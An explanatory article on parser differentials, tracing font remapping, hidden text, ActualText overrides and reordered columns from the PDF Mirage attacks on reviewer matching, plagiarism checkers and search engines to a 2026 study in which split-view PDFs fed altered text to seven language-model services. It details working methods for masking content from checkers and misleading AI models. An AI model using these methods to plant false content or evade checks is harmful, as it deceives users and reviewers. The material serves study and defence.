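# Parser differentials, or why different tools read different content from the same file

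## How a file becomes text, and where tools disagree

A parser is a program, or part of one, that turns the bytes of a file into structured content such as a page, a table or a list of settings. A parser differential occurs when two parsers take materially different content from the same input. For example, one program may display a contract on a screen while another passes its text to a language model, and a differential between them means that the person and the model read different text from the same file. Differentials also arise between a virus scanner and the program that later opens the file, and between the editor that displays source code and the compiler that translates it.

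Parsers for the same format can disagree in harmful ways, but developers mostly assume they won't, as Ali and Smith observed in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns* (2023). In 2009, Dan Kaminsky, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson found such disagreements over X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their names to browsers. The authority that signs a certificate and the browser that checks it could read different site names from the same bytes. Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), credit that work with the concept of parser differentials and count more than twenty in it. Ali and Smith trace earlier cases to a web shop program in 2000 and to Internet Explorer in 2003, where the code that displayed a web address stopped at a special character while the code that fetched the page read on.

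### Bytes, code points and glyphs

A file is a sequence of numbers, each between 0 and 255. To represent writing, most software now uses Unicode, a standard that assigns every character a number called a code point, such as 65 for the capital A and 1072 for the small Cyrillic а. A code point doesn't specify the character's shape, or glyph, which comes from a font, a collection of glyphs. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard on its design principles, leaves glyphs to font makers and describes a font with its drawing software as "an arbitrary mapping" from characters to shapes.

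In OpenType, a common font format, the font's cmap table links each character code to a glyph number. A code without a glyph maps to glyph 0, which marks a missing character. The table does not guarantee that the glyph for code point 65, the letter A, looks like an A. Characters and shapes also do not match one to one. A font may draw "fi" as one joined shape or as two, an Arabic letter changes shape with its place in the word, and the Latin a and the Cyrillic а look the same but have different code points. The shapes on a page are therefore not enough to identify the code points they represent.

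A renderer, such as a PDF viewer or a browser, turns character codes into the shapes people see. A PDF page is a list of drawing commands, each of which places character codes in a given font at given coordinates. The renderer looks up the glyphs and paints them without having to identify the letters they represent.

A text extractor converts character codes to Unicode code points, usually without drawing the page, and its output is called the extracted view. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, describe the steps for PDF. If the font has a ToUnicode table, the extractor uses the Unicode text listed there for each code. Without that table, it infers the characters from the glyph names, and without names, it treats the raw code as a code point. Each fallback leaves more to the judgement of the extractor's developer. The extractor must also put the text in order,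 because a PDF can list its drawing commands in any sequence. Some programs keep that sequence, and others rebuild the lines from the coordinates.

Optical character recognition (OCR) recognises letters by their shape in the image the renderer produces. It does not use the ToUnicode table and cannot return text that the renderer never painted, though it can misread a shape. Products that accept uploads may use extraction, OCR or both. The ingestion path is the chain of software that turns an upload into what a model receives, and users do not usually see the text it produces.

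### What a faithful extraction has to satisfy

Suppose that an invoice has three lines: "Paper, 40 euros", "Ink, 90 euros" and "Total due, 130 euros". Liu and Ming write V(D) for the set of claims that a person can take from the displayed document D, and X_e(D) for the set of claims in the text that an extractor e returns. They ask two things of the extractor. Soundness means that the extracted text adds nothing material: it contains no material claim that is absent from the page or contradicts it. Completeness means that the extracted text leaves out nothing material that the page contains. With K for the set of claims that are material to the task, the conditions become:

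- Soundness: X_e(D) ∩ K ⊆ V(D)
- Completeness: V(D) ∩ K ⊆ X_e(D)

Together, the two requirements mean that a person and an extractor must get the same material claims from the file. The exact characters can differ, so an extractor may drop a decorative line or rejoin a hyphenated word without violating either requirement.

Liu and Ming define a claim as material to a task if its presence, absence or contradiction would change the answer to a question or the facts in a summary. An extraction that garbles the price of ink is therefore faithful for someone who asks only for the total. A company that extracts text once and stores it for later questions cannot know which claims will matter, so it needs the conditions to hold for nearly all of them. V(D) also has to be determined carefully, because renderers can differ. Liu and Ming fixed it for their test files by inspecting each page by hand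 in ten rendering tools.

The invoice can go wrong in several ways.

| Kind of disagreement | What the second program takes from the file | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Added content | The three lines, and a fourth: "Paid in full" | Soundness |
| Dropped content | Paper and the total, but no ink | Completeness |
| Changed value | Total due, 180 euros | Both |
| Changed order | Paper, 90 euros; ink, 40 euros; total due, 130 euros | Both |
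| Different format | An archive of other files, and no invoice | Completeness, and soundness if the archive's contents add claims |

Some products filter out added content by removing text that the page does not show. This doesn't help with the changed total, because the page shows a number in that place and there is no extra text to remove. The reordered invoice is even harder to catch. Every word and figure on the page is in the extracted text and the sum is right, but the extracted text pairs both prices with the wrong goods.

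The last row of the table describes a polyglot, a file that is valid in two or more formats, such as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive. Trail of Bits' *Two New Tools that Tame the Treachery of Files* distinguishes polyglots from files that two readers of the same format interpret differently, such as a PDF that shows one content in Adobe Acrobat and another in Foxit Reader. Programs may read a polyglot differently even if each follows its format's rules perfectly, because they treat it as different formats. The two PDF viewers parse the file as the same format but still get different content. The security firm concludes from both cases that "a file has no intrinsic meaning" apart from the parser that interprets it.

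A parser differential can mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Prompt injection, by contrast, means placing instructions in material that a model will process, in the hope that it will follow them. An invoice with a visible line telling any AI system to approve payment is a prompt injection but not a differential, since the person and the model receive the same text. If the invoice instead shows a person 130 euros while the model receives 180, that is a differential without an injection. One file can contain both, when the hidden text is itself an instruction, but they call for different defences. A model that ignores every instruction in a document will still report 180 euros, because that is the figure it received. Liu and Ming separated the two in their experiments by hiding false claims and altered answers, with no commands to the model.

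### Why tools disagree

Ali and Smith collected eighteen known differentials and sorted them by root cause into eight groups, with some cases in more than one group. They picked cases whose cause they could establish from public information, so their counts do not show which causes are common. The causes arise at stages ranging from the writing of a standard to a person reading a screen.

Some standards don't settle how to read every input. JSON, a text format for exchanging data, stores values under names, and its specification recommends but does not require that names within an object be unique. When a name is repeated, a program has to choose which value to use. Most parsers take the last one, but seven of the 49 that the security firm Bishop Fox tested take the first, according to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025). If a service that checks permissions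 uses one kind and the service that carries out the request uses the other, the action checked is not the action performed. Ali and Smith found the same split in how web software handles a repeated parameter in a web address. The Go language's library returns the first value and the Python framework Django returns the last, and both document this behaviour.

Parsers that tolerate faulty input have to make more of these choices. Internet engineers long followed the advice to "be liberal in what you accept", which keeps old and badly written files usable. But specifications seldom define how to repair invalid input, so each programmer invents a repair. In 2020 a researcher found that several parsers in Apple's iOS accepted the same invalid comment in XML, a markup format. One parser skipped text as part of the comment while another used it, and that text could contain an app's permissions.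 PDF readers are especially forgiving. Momot and colleagues object that when these readers correct faulty files, an outside checker can't tell a harmless defect from a malicious one. Trail of Bits adds that PDF has redundant and potentially conflicting ways to state an object's length, along with decades of incomplete specifications and dozens of conflicting implementations.

Other differentials come from features that work as intended. The designers of PDF introduced the ToUnicode table so that search and accessibility tools would work with fonts that use non-standard codes. ActualText lets a document declare the text that part of a page represents. Both are useful only because they can supply information the renderer doesn't use, and the PDF standard does not require them to match the painted page. Liu and Ming note that this was reasonable because PDF predates the practice of feeding documents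 to language models.

A bug in one program can cause a differential, but a differential can also arise between programs that each work as specified. Android once used two parsers for app packages, one to verify the signature and one to extract the files. The verifier misread a large length as a negative number, so it checked different bytes from those that the phone installed. A programmer could find that fault by comparing the verifier with the specification. The same check would not reveal the disagreement between the JSON parsers, because each conforms to its standard and passes its own tests, and the disagreement exists only once somebody connects them. Correcting one program may not prevent a recurrence, and Android's developers eventually moved the handling of package input to a single parser.

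### The language-theoretic school

The most ambitious account of these failures comes from language-theoretic security, or LangSec. Robert J. Hansen and Meredith Patterson presented early ideas for it at the Black Hat security conference in 2005, and *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) worked out the theory. A formal language is a set of strings, which a grammar can define by fixed rules. LangSec's main claim, restated for its 2026 workshop, is that the only way to make software open to untrusted input trustworthy is to treat all valid input as a formal language and write the input-handling code as a parser for that language. The parser checks the whole input before the rest of the program acts on any of it, and rejects whatever does not fit. For formats already in use, LangSec proposes filtering files down to a safe subset.

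The LangSec school also wants formats to be simple, for a mathematical reason. Two parsers of one format should accept the same inputs, so it would help to confirm that their grammars G and H define the same language, L(G) = L(H). No algorithm can decide this for every pair of context-free grammars, whose rules allow nesting such as brackets within brackets. An algorithm does exist for deterministic context-free grammars, which a program can process from left to right, with a single stack for memory and without guessing. Sassaman and colleagues argue that when formats go beyond this deterministic class, implementations drift into "mutually intelligible dialects" that match in ordinary traffic but differ on input that an attacker has crafted. *The Tower of Babel*, a LangSec paper, argues that where recognising valid input is undecidable, "no amount of input-checking code or testing will suffice".

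The theorem rules out only a general method for deciding whether two parsers agree. It may still be possible to prove that two particular parsers agree, and the theorem does not imply that any given pair disagrees. But it applies to many formats. Sassaman and colleagues place any format in which one field determines the structure of another, as a length field does, beyond the context-free class. They count PDF as undecidable, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript programs.

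As evidence that the discipline works, Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had reported between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that avoiding the design faults on their list would have prevented 35 of them. The researchers are committed advocates of the discipline, and their estimate covers all kinds of bad input handling, including parser differentials.

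Ali and Smith work within this tradition but find its basic model too simple. In that model, two parsers accept the same valid input and build different parse trees, the branching structures that record how the parts of an input fit together. In real cases, the input is often invalid. For example, the parsers in the video-calling service Zoom accepted a malformed character and split it differently, so one chat message arrived as two. Sometimes the trees match and only the interpretation differs, as when a server in front of the code-hosting service GitLab ignored a header that the server behind it acted on. In four of their eighteen cases, the second parser is a person.

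They also correct the mathematics, and the result is encouraging. To rule out differentials, two grammars must accept the same strings and give each string the same parse tree. This stricter property is easier to test. Replacing every rule A → w with A → [w] adds brackets to the output that record the shape of the tree. The bracketed grammars are deterministic, so the existing algorithm can compare them even when it could not compare the originals. But much software has no grammar to compare. Programmers scatter their checks through the code, and Ali and Smith found one parser that relied on a command-line search tool to look for a keyword.

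Even a perfect grammar would not stop tools from disagreeing about the text of some PDFs. A strict parser could reject fonts with missing or malformed fields, which would prevent the disagreements that come from repairing them. But a ToUnicode table that maps the code for a drawn R to the letter A is well formed, and a grammar for the file has no rule about what a glyph looks like. A safe subset of PDF could ban ToUnicode tables, but this would impair the search and accessibility functions they support. Otherwise, someone has to compare the table with the rendered page.

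## PDF Mirage: fonts that show one letter and report another

A PDF page can show the letter R while a text extractor returns the letter A, because the renderer and the extractor look up the same character code in different tables. For the letter R, a PDF typically stores the code 82 (52 in hexadecimal) and names the font to draw it in. Most PDFs embed their fonts so that the page looks the same on a computer that lacks them.

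Up to three tables link the code to a letter:

| Table | Where it is | What it links | Which program uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font cmap | Inside the embedded font | Character codes to glyph numbers | The renderer, for many fonts |
| Encoding | In the PDF's description of the font | Character codes to glyph names | The renderer, and the extractor if there is no ToUnicode table |
| ToUnicode table | In the PDF's description of the font | Character codes to Unicode text | The extractor |

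The font cmap is easy to confuse with the ToUnicode table, because the PDF standard calls the table's format a CMap. Changing the font cmap can change the shapes drawn on the page, whereas deleting the ToUnicode table doesn't affect how the page looks.

### From character code to extracted letter

An extractor tries the ToUnicode table first, then the glyph names and finally the raw code. It finds the names in the font's encoding and looks them up in the Adobe Glyph List, which pairs glyph names with Unicode characters.

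In an ordinary file, every step maps code 82 to R. The ToUnicode table lists R, the encoding gives a glyph named R, and 82 is the Unicode code point of R.

Liu and Ming's example differs from the ordinary file only in one ToUnicode entry, which pairs code 82 with hexadecimal 41, the code point of A. The renderer doesn't use the ToUnicode table, so it still paints R. The extractor uses the entry and returns A without checking the encoding, which would have given R. The file contains no hidden or additional text. The entry applies wherever the page uses that code in that font, so a page that shows RIVER would yield AIVEA.

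The same disagreement can come from the font. Suppose the page stores the code for A and the ToUnicode table correctly lists A, but the embedded font contains a drawing of an R for that code. A person still sees R and the extractor still returns A, but the false information is in the drawing. This makes no difference to the reader, but it matters to anyone trying to detect the mismatch.

### Why the standard permits it

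Many legitimate PDFs use character codes that do not match the letters on the page. The Symbol font, which word processors have offered for decades, draws a Greek α for code 97, the code for the Latin a. PDF software also often embeds only the glyphs a document needs and numbers them in order of appearance, so code 1 may stand for T and code 2 for h. In both cases, an extractor cannot identify the letters from the codes alone and relies on the ToUnicode table for the right text.

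Without the table, searching such a document for "The" may find nothing, copied text may come out garbled, and a screen reader, which speaks text aloud for blind users, may produce gibberish. *Noroboto*, a demonstration of remapped fonts in contracts by the legal-software company Tritium, gives one reason to embed fonts. A font's measurements determine where pages break, and page numbers can have legal meaning.

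The PDF standard, ISO 32000, does not require extracted text to match the displayed page. Such a rule would be hard to write because whether a shape is an R depends on how people read it, and fonts draw the letter in thousands of ways.

An extractor could use a simpler test that compares the ToUnicode table with the encoding and the raw code. This would catch the published example, where two of the three sources still indicate R. It would also flag the Symbol font and every font with codes numbered from 1. It would miss a font with altered drawings, because all three sources indicate A.

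### Three services that trusted the extracted text

In *PDF Mirage* (2017), Markwood, Shen and colleagues at the University of South Florida showed what such fonts could do to real services. They called the technique content masking. They chose three kinds of service that accept PDFs and extract the text without considering the font: software that assigns reviewers to research papers, plagiarism checkers and search engines. These services avoided OCR because of the computing power it required. The researchers also thought people trust PDFs more than other documents because common programs such as Word can't edit them.

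Large conferences use software to match submitted papers with reviewers. INFOCOM, a conference on computer networks, used latent semantic indexing, which counts the words in each document, condenses the counts into a smaller set of numbers and uses those numbers to score how similar two documents are. A paper goes to reviewers whose publications use similar words. An author colluding with a reviewer could therefore submit a paper that looks normal on the page but whose extracted text contains that reviewer's characteristic terms.

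To test this, Markwood and colleagues rebuilt INFOCOM's system and trained it on 2,094 recent papers by the 114 programme committee members of a well-known security conference. They used 100 other papers as submissions and measured how the similarity score rose as they masked more words, and how many masked words and fonts each paper needed to reach the chosen reviewer. They counted fonts because a font draws a given code the same way throughout a document, so showing A as R in one word and as T in another takes two fonts. They concluded that authors and reviewers could collude in this way, and they also matched papers to three chosen reviewers at once. The test covered only the software's matching, whereas the organisers of a real conference may also weigh reviewers' preferences or change assignments by hand.

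Reviewer assignment has since changed. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI* (2024) describes the wide use of SPECTER, a language model that turns each paper into a list of numbers representing its content. It also examines how colluding researchers could manipulate the matching without any font trick, so preventing font tricks would not be enough to make the assignment trustworthy. The technique could also help conference organisers. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) considers font embedding as one way to pass a hidden instruction to a reviewer's language model, so that the review it writes contains a detectable watermark.

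To evade plagiarism checkers, Markwood and colleagues reversed the roles of the two texts. The page shows the copied passage, while the extractor gets gibberish that matches nothing in the checker's database. A score of zero would look odd because any two English texts share common phrases, so they left part of the text unmasked and aimed for a similarity score between 5% and 15%. They tried three ways of choosing the unmasked part on ten published papers with Turnitin, a checker that many universities use. Correctly extracted text from these papers should have matched closely, but they reported that they could reach small scores that looked natural.

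Turnitin now flags hidden text, replaced characters and other manipulations for reviewers, and its guide describes such tricks as common on YouTube and social media. A flag for hidden text cannot by itself expose a remapped font, because every masked character is visible on the page. A checker might detect that the extracted text is not in any language, but this method fails when the masked words are real, as they were in the reviewer test.

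The third experiment concerned search engines. A spammer could publish a PDF that the engine indexes under popular search terms and that displays an advertisement, or something illegal, when a user opens it. Markwood and colleagues masked five well-known papers as gibberish and submitted them to four search engines. The documents used about 84 fonts, one for each glyph. All four engines indexed the papers, and the results were the same for all five:

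| Search engine | Did the masking work? | Did the papers get past spam detection? | Did the engine later remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Bing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yahoo | Yes | Not at first, but later | No |
| DuckDuckGo | Yes | Yes | No |

Five documents is a small sample, and a file that uses 84 fonts to turn a whole paper into gibberish is conspicuous, so Google's success against it is weak evidence that Google would catch a document with a handful of altered words. *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems* (Xiong et al., 2025), an expanded version of the study, reports that Google and the other three engines all accepted masked content into their indexes. Either Google's earlier protection had lapsed or it did not extend to the newer test files. The 2025 article also applies the technique to QR codes and barcodes.

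### Checking the font instead of the page

One remedy is to run OCR on every page and compare the result with the extracted text, but Markwood and colleagues objected that this takes a lot of computing and raises many false alarms. By their count, a typical document has 50,000 to 75,000 characters, and OCR can misread any of them.

Their alternative was to apply OCR to the font. A font draws a given character code the same way every time, so each glyph needs to be checked only once, however often it appears in the document. *Content masking attacks against information-based services and defenses thereto* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a patent on the method, describes a program that takes a character code from the file, draws the character in the embedded font and runs OCR on the drawing. The program then compares the result with the code, and a mismatch suggests masking.

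This leaves 100 to 2,000 characters to check per document, at least 25 times fewer than the full pages contain. Some files embed a complete font, which can hold up to 65,536 characters, so the program first scans the document for the character codes it uses and checks only those.

Fewer readings also mean fewer errors. Suppose OCR misreads one character in 1,000, independently of the others. It would produce about 60 false mismatches on a document of 60,000 characters, but an average of only 0.5 on 500 distinct glyphs. The chance of at least one false mismatch among those glyphs is still 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, so a service that rejected every file with a mismatch would reject many legitimate ones. The error rate may also be higher for isolated glyphs, because OCR on a full page can use the surrounding word to tell a capital O from a zero.

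Some characters cause false alarms every time. The Icelandic letter þ looks so much like p that OCR returns p, which doesn't match the code. The researchers therefore ran OCR on fonts in advance and listed the characters that resemble ordinary letters, such as ã for a. The program treats each listed character as the letter it resembles. But this means the check also misses real substitutions between them, such as when the page shows a and the extracted text has ã. A changed accent usually does little harm, but if the list had to include O and zero, or capital I and the digit 1, the check could miss changes to an account number.

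Markwood and colleagues compared their method with full-page OCR in three small experiments. They tested accuracy on ten PDFs in which masked characters made up 5% to 20% of the text. They then tested the effect of length on ten PDFs of one to ten pages, and speed on twenty PDFs of one to twenty pages, all with 30% of the text masked. They concluded that checking the font was more accurate and more efficient than full-page OCR. However, they made all of these files themselves and put masked characters in each one. A company that screens uploads receives mostly genuine documents, so even a low rate of false alarms creates work. A tampered document might also have only one digit changed, which is far less than 5% of the text. The method should still detect that change, since even one wrong glyph is a mismatch, but an ordinary OCR error also looks like a single mismatch.

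The program has to compare the drawn letter with the Unicode text that the extractor returns, not with the raw character code. In Liu and Ming's example, the font draws an R for code 82, which is the code of R, but the extractor returns A. A program that followed the patent's wording literally would compare the drawing with the raw code and find nothing wrong. The method also covers only fonts, so it would miss a PDF that misleads an extractor through invisible text or a different reading order.

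The University of South Florida filed for the patent in December 2020 and received it in October 2023. The US National Science Foundation has funded work to turn the research into tools for companies. Liu's *Creating Content Verification Tools to Protect Document Integrity* describes a toolkit for defending against more advanced masking that uses adversarial machine learning, the design of inputs that cause a recognition program to make mistakes. Such masking would threaten any check that relies on OCR, because someone who controls the font also controls the shapes that OCR reads.

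### The same fonts and language models

Some language models also extract text from PDFs. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested six platforms with PDFs that had remapped fonts but looked ordinary to a person. Several widely used multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, returned the wrong text. Most platforms that relied on text extraction were vulnerable, while those that used OCR were robust. The researchers also showed that an automated check on files submitted to a preprint server was unreliable.

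The ability to interpret images did not protect these models, because it helps only if the platform gives the model an image of the page. The files also complied with the PDF standard, so a program that rejects malformed PDFs would have accepted them. Little had changed in this respect since 2017, but the services used the text differently. A user who opens a search result sees at once that the page does not match the search, whereas a user who receives a language model's fluent answer has no reason to doubt it without having read the document. A user who has read the document may assume that the model misunderstood it, when the model received a different text. Custom fonts can cause the same confusion on web pages.

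Luo and colleagues recommend that security-sensitive systems render the page and read the image with computer vision. This is close to the remedy that Markwood and colleagues rejected in 2017 because it required too much computation. It is more practical now that many models can take page images directly, though reading every page as an image still takes more computation than extracting its text. The protection also works only while the platform relies on images alone. Liu and Ming observed one commercial web product whose model received extracted text from longer PDFs but not from short ones, so a font that had no effect in a short contract could still deceive the model in a long one.

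## PDFs uploaded to language models: the 2026 split-view study

Earlier researchers had shown that particular tricks could carry false text from a PDF into a language model. In their 2026 study, Liu and Ming of Tulane University searched the PDF format for places where the page and its extracted text can differ, then traced each difference through PDF software and into the answers of seven language-model services. They call a PDF whose page and extracted text differ a split-view PDF, and each reproducible mechanism that causes such a difference an extraction gap. One web product they examined, Google's Gemini chat, switched from page images to extracted text in longer PDFs.

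The study confirmed 25 gaps. Each gap misled at least one of 16 PDF programs, and each of the seven services answered from the wrong text for at least 12 of the gaps.

### From 532 groups of test files to 25 gaps

The PDF standard is written in prose, which makes it hard to search systematically. Liu and Ming therefore worked from the Arlington PDF Model, a set of tables that lists the objects a PDF can contain, each object's fields and the values those fields accept. They used a language model to search the tables for rules that two programmers might implement differently, such as which files need a particular field or what default value to use when a field is missing. They required the model to quote the table entry behind every suggestion, treated the suggestions as guesses and relied on tests to confirm them.

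They kept the suggestions that could affect either the drawn page or the extracted text, and generated small PDFs to test them. This gave 532 groups of files, each with several variants of one idea. They ran the files through the open-source PDF engines in their collection and narrowed the groups in three steps:

| Number left | What remained |
|---|---|
| 532 groups | All the test files |
| 154 groups | At least two engines drew visibly different pages or extracted different text |
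| 72 groups | The engines extracted different text |
| 25 gaps | Separate mechanisms that leave the page looking the same while the extracted text departs from it |

The second step removed 82 groups in which the engines differed only in how they drew the page, because the study was about text. Those differences could still affect a model that receives page images.

The last step involved the most judgement. Many of the 72 groups produced the same wrong text for the same reason, so Liu and Ming merged them and made one representative file for each mechanism. A mechanism entered the catalogue only if the page looked stable, the extractor returned some text that differed from the page, and a single PDF feature explained the difference. The catalogue's 25 entries are therefore mechanisms, each of which can carry any number of false statements. The count also depends on what the language model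 suggested and which engines were included, and Liu and Ming do not present the catalogue as complete. In their own review of earlier work on PDFs and language models, they found no direct counterpart for 14 of the 25.

### Four families of gaps

| Family | Gaps | Why the extracted text differs from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file supplies separate text for extractors |
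| Hidden text | 11 | The file contains text that a reader of the page cannot see |
| Reading order | 3 | The file lists visible text in a different order from the page |
| Font decoding | 8 | Information about the font is missing or misleading, so extractors have to infer the letters |

One of the semantic overrides is the false ToUnicode entry from *PDF Mirage* and related work. The other two use ActualText, which lets a document specify the text of part of a page. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows SAFE but its ActualText is FRAUD. An extractor that supports ActualText returns FRAUD, and one that doesn't returns SAFE. The program with better accessibility support gives the wrong answer here, which makes it hard to call either program faulty.

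In the hidden-text family, the false words are in the file as ordinary text but are not visible on the page. They may be transparent, the same colour as the background, outside the edge of the paper or underneath another object. Many extractors decode the text without working out what the finished page looks like. They cannot discard all invisible text, because a searchable scan is often a picture of the page with an invisible layer of OCR text, and an extractor that dropped the layer would return nothing. A shape that covers a word can also come later in the file than the word itself, so an extractor would have to do most of what a renderer does to exclude all hidden text.

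The reading-order family involves no hidden text at all. Liu and Ming's main example is a page with six items in two columns:

| Left column | Right column |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |
| E | F |

A person reading across the rows gets A, B, C, D, E, F, but the file lists the whole left column before the right one. An extractor that keeps the file's order returns A, C, E, B, D, F, while one that sorts the items by their coordinates can recover the order on the page. Both extractors return all six items with every letter correct.

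The change matters when neighbouring items belong together. If the left column held "Paper", "Ink" and "Total due" and the right column their amounts, the extracted text would run "Paper, Ink, Total due, 40, 90, 130". A model could still match the labels to the amounts by counting, because each column has three entries. If the price of ink were blank, the text would end in "40, 130" and would not show which item had no price.

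Sorting text by coordinates fails on some layouts. People read a two-column newspaper article down the left column first, so a program that read straight across would join unrelated sentences. The extractor has to determine whether the text is a table or columns of prose, and the PDF may not contain that information.

Font-decoding gaps arise because drawing a letter takes less information than identifying it. When a font lacks some of the usual information, renderers generally still draw the page correctly, but extractors recover the text in different ways. One test page shows ABC in a font whose glyph names do not match the shapes. Liu and Ming gave it to seven PDF loaders for LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models. Three loaders returned ABC, one returned CAB, two returned the glyph names and one returned nothing. In another test, a missing entry led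 some extractors to read the character codes in pairs and turn English text into Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

### Results for 16 PDF programs

For the first round of tests, Liu and Ming made a one-page PDF for each gap. Each file contained a canary, a harmless marker string that shows which tools pick it up. Ten of the 16 programs, including three commercial readers (Adobe Acrobat, Foxit and PDF Expert), could both draw a page and extract its text. The other six, including PyPDF, Docling and LlamaParse, prepare documents for other software, and the researchers examined only their text output.

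The study compared the text that each of the ten programs extracted with the page that the same program drew, first using OCR and then by eye. A mismatch therefore could not come from choosing an unusually strict viewer as the reference.

None of the ten always extracted text that matched the pages it displayed. Pdfium, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, diverged on 22 of the 25 gaps, MuPDF and PDF Expert on 19 each, and Adobe Acrobat on nine, the fewest. Acrobat's count slightly understates its problems, because its text export failed on several of the incomplete fonts and Liu and Ming did not count a failure as a false reading. A failed export still leaves the user without the text, although it is easier to notice than a wrong word. The counts for the six text-only programs ranged from 10 gaps for LlamaParse to 20 for PyPDF.

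The totals conceal large differences between mechanisms:

| What the file contained | Programs that draw and extract (of 10) | Text-only programs (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| A false ToUnicode entry | 7 | 6 |
| False ActualText for a whole word or passage | 5 | 0 |
| Text outside the edge of the page | 3 | 4 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 6 |
| The two-column page | 6 | 2 |

A company that chose the extractor with the lowest total could still get one that fails on the kind of document it receives most. The pipelines that ignored ActualText did well on the ActualText row only because they lacked the feature. All six pipelines accepted the false ToUnicode entry.

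OpenDataLoader was the only extractor in the group whose makers advertised built-in protection against hidden prompts in PDFs. In the configuration that Liu and Ming tested, it removed three kinds of hidden text, including text in switched-off layers. It let through the other eight kinds, along with the false ToUnicode entry and two of the three pages with reordered text. Filtering is harder after extraction because the plain text no longer records whether a word was visible. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested detectors on generated one-page PDFs. A classifier limited to extracted text missed many hidden instructions, while a detector that also used the file's structure caught most of them.

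### Results for seven language-model services

False text in the extractor's output may not reach a model's answer, because the model might ignore it or the service might clean it up first. For the second round, Liu and Ming put the gaps into realistic one-page documents and sent them to seven services through their APIs, the interfaces companies provide for other software. They chose the most capable model from each company that accepted PDFs this way in March 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.2 and three Chinese models, GLM-5.1, Qwen-Long and Kimi K2.6.

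Some tests asked the model for a summary of two or three sentences. In one, the page showed a short news story about a public library that reopened after repairs, but the extractor received a different passage. The test succeeded if the summary reported the claim that was absent from the page. Other tests asked a question with a short answer. In one, the page showed the review code LARK-27, but the extracted text had LARK-27XQ9, and the test succeeded if the model returned the longer code. Thirteen gaps had a summary test, and eleven of those also had a question test. Another twelve gaps had only a question test, which made 36 tests in all.

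Liu and Ming sent each test to each service ten times, in separate calls. They read every summary that their keyword search had marked as a success, and did not count responses that only warned the user about hidden text.

The researchers also repeated all 36 tests without the gap, keeping the visible page and the question the same. They ran each of these controls five times on each service, 1,260 runs in all, and none produced the false claim or answer. This shows that the false statements came from the files and that the models had not guessed or invented them.

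| Model | Company | Gaps through the API (of 25) | Gaps through web chat (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | xAI | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen-Long (web chat: Qwen 3.5) | Alibaba | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 14 | 14 |

The API figures count a gap as exposed if at least one of the ten calls succeeded, which could make a rare failure look routine. However, when any call succeeded, usually at least eight did. This was true of 65 of the 69 combinations of service and gap with any success in the summary tests, and 96 of 100 in the question tests. Ten calls still give only a rough estimate of the true rate. Liu and Ming calculate that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and eight out of ten with anything from 49% to 94%.

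The totals give the same weight to a gap that replaces a whole paragraph and to one that garbles a short code, so they do not reliably rank the services by danger. Hidden text also accounts for 11 of the 25 gaps, so a service that blocked all of it would greatly improve its total even if it still accepted a false ToUnicode entry.

The services differed in the kinds of failures as well as the number. GPT-5.4 was exposed to every override and every kind of hidden text. Hidden text made up ten of Gemini's twelve gaps. Qwen-Long gave wrong answers on all three reading-order pages, which suggests that its extractor keeps the order of the text in the file. Kimi's service mostly dropped standalone hidden paragraphs but often kept a few hidden characters attached to a visible line, so its filter seems to work on larger blocks of text. All of this is inferred from the output, since the companies'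 extraction software is not open to inspection.

### How much depends on the ingestion path

Liu and Ming argue that exposure depends mainly on the ingestion path and that a model's name is a poor guide to it. Part of their evidence is that Gemini 3 had 12 gaps through the API and none in web chat, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 15 through the API and 19 in web chat. Qwen's figures cannot support the point because its chat product used a different model. The researchers ran the web tests by hand, so small differences such as Grok's 17 and 18 are weak evidence.

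Cloud companies offer some of the same models on their own platforms, which allows a cleaner comparison. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. The four gaps absent on Azure were three kinds of off-page or extremely small text and the two-column page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 15 gaps through both Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock.

A single model on one cloud platform can have more than one ingestion path. Anthropic's developer guide *PDF support* describes two on Bedrock's Converse interface. The model receives each page as both an image and text when citations are on, but only the text when they are off. A developer might change that setting to adjust how answers look, without expecting it to affect what the model receives.

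Liu and Ming then compared different models from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in capability and price, but all three had the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 had 21 each, and GPT-5.5 had 18. The three gaps that disappeared with GPT-5.5 involved the same kinds of off-page or tiny text as the three that had disappeared on Azure. Since the model had not changed on Azure, the match suggests that OpenAI had also changed its text processing, but the newer model and newer extraction service arrived together, so the test cannot fully separate their effects.

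Running a model on one's own computer did not remove the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two applications for doing this, passed false text to the model for 16 and 17 gaps respectively. For these applications, Liu and Ming checked the text the model received rather than its answers, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for the online services. Both applications returned the visible text in the ActualText tests because their extractors do not support the feature. LM Studio timed out on three of the incomplete fonts. A local application keeps a confidential file off other companies' servers, but the user still depends on the extractor the developer included.

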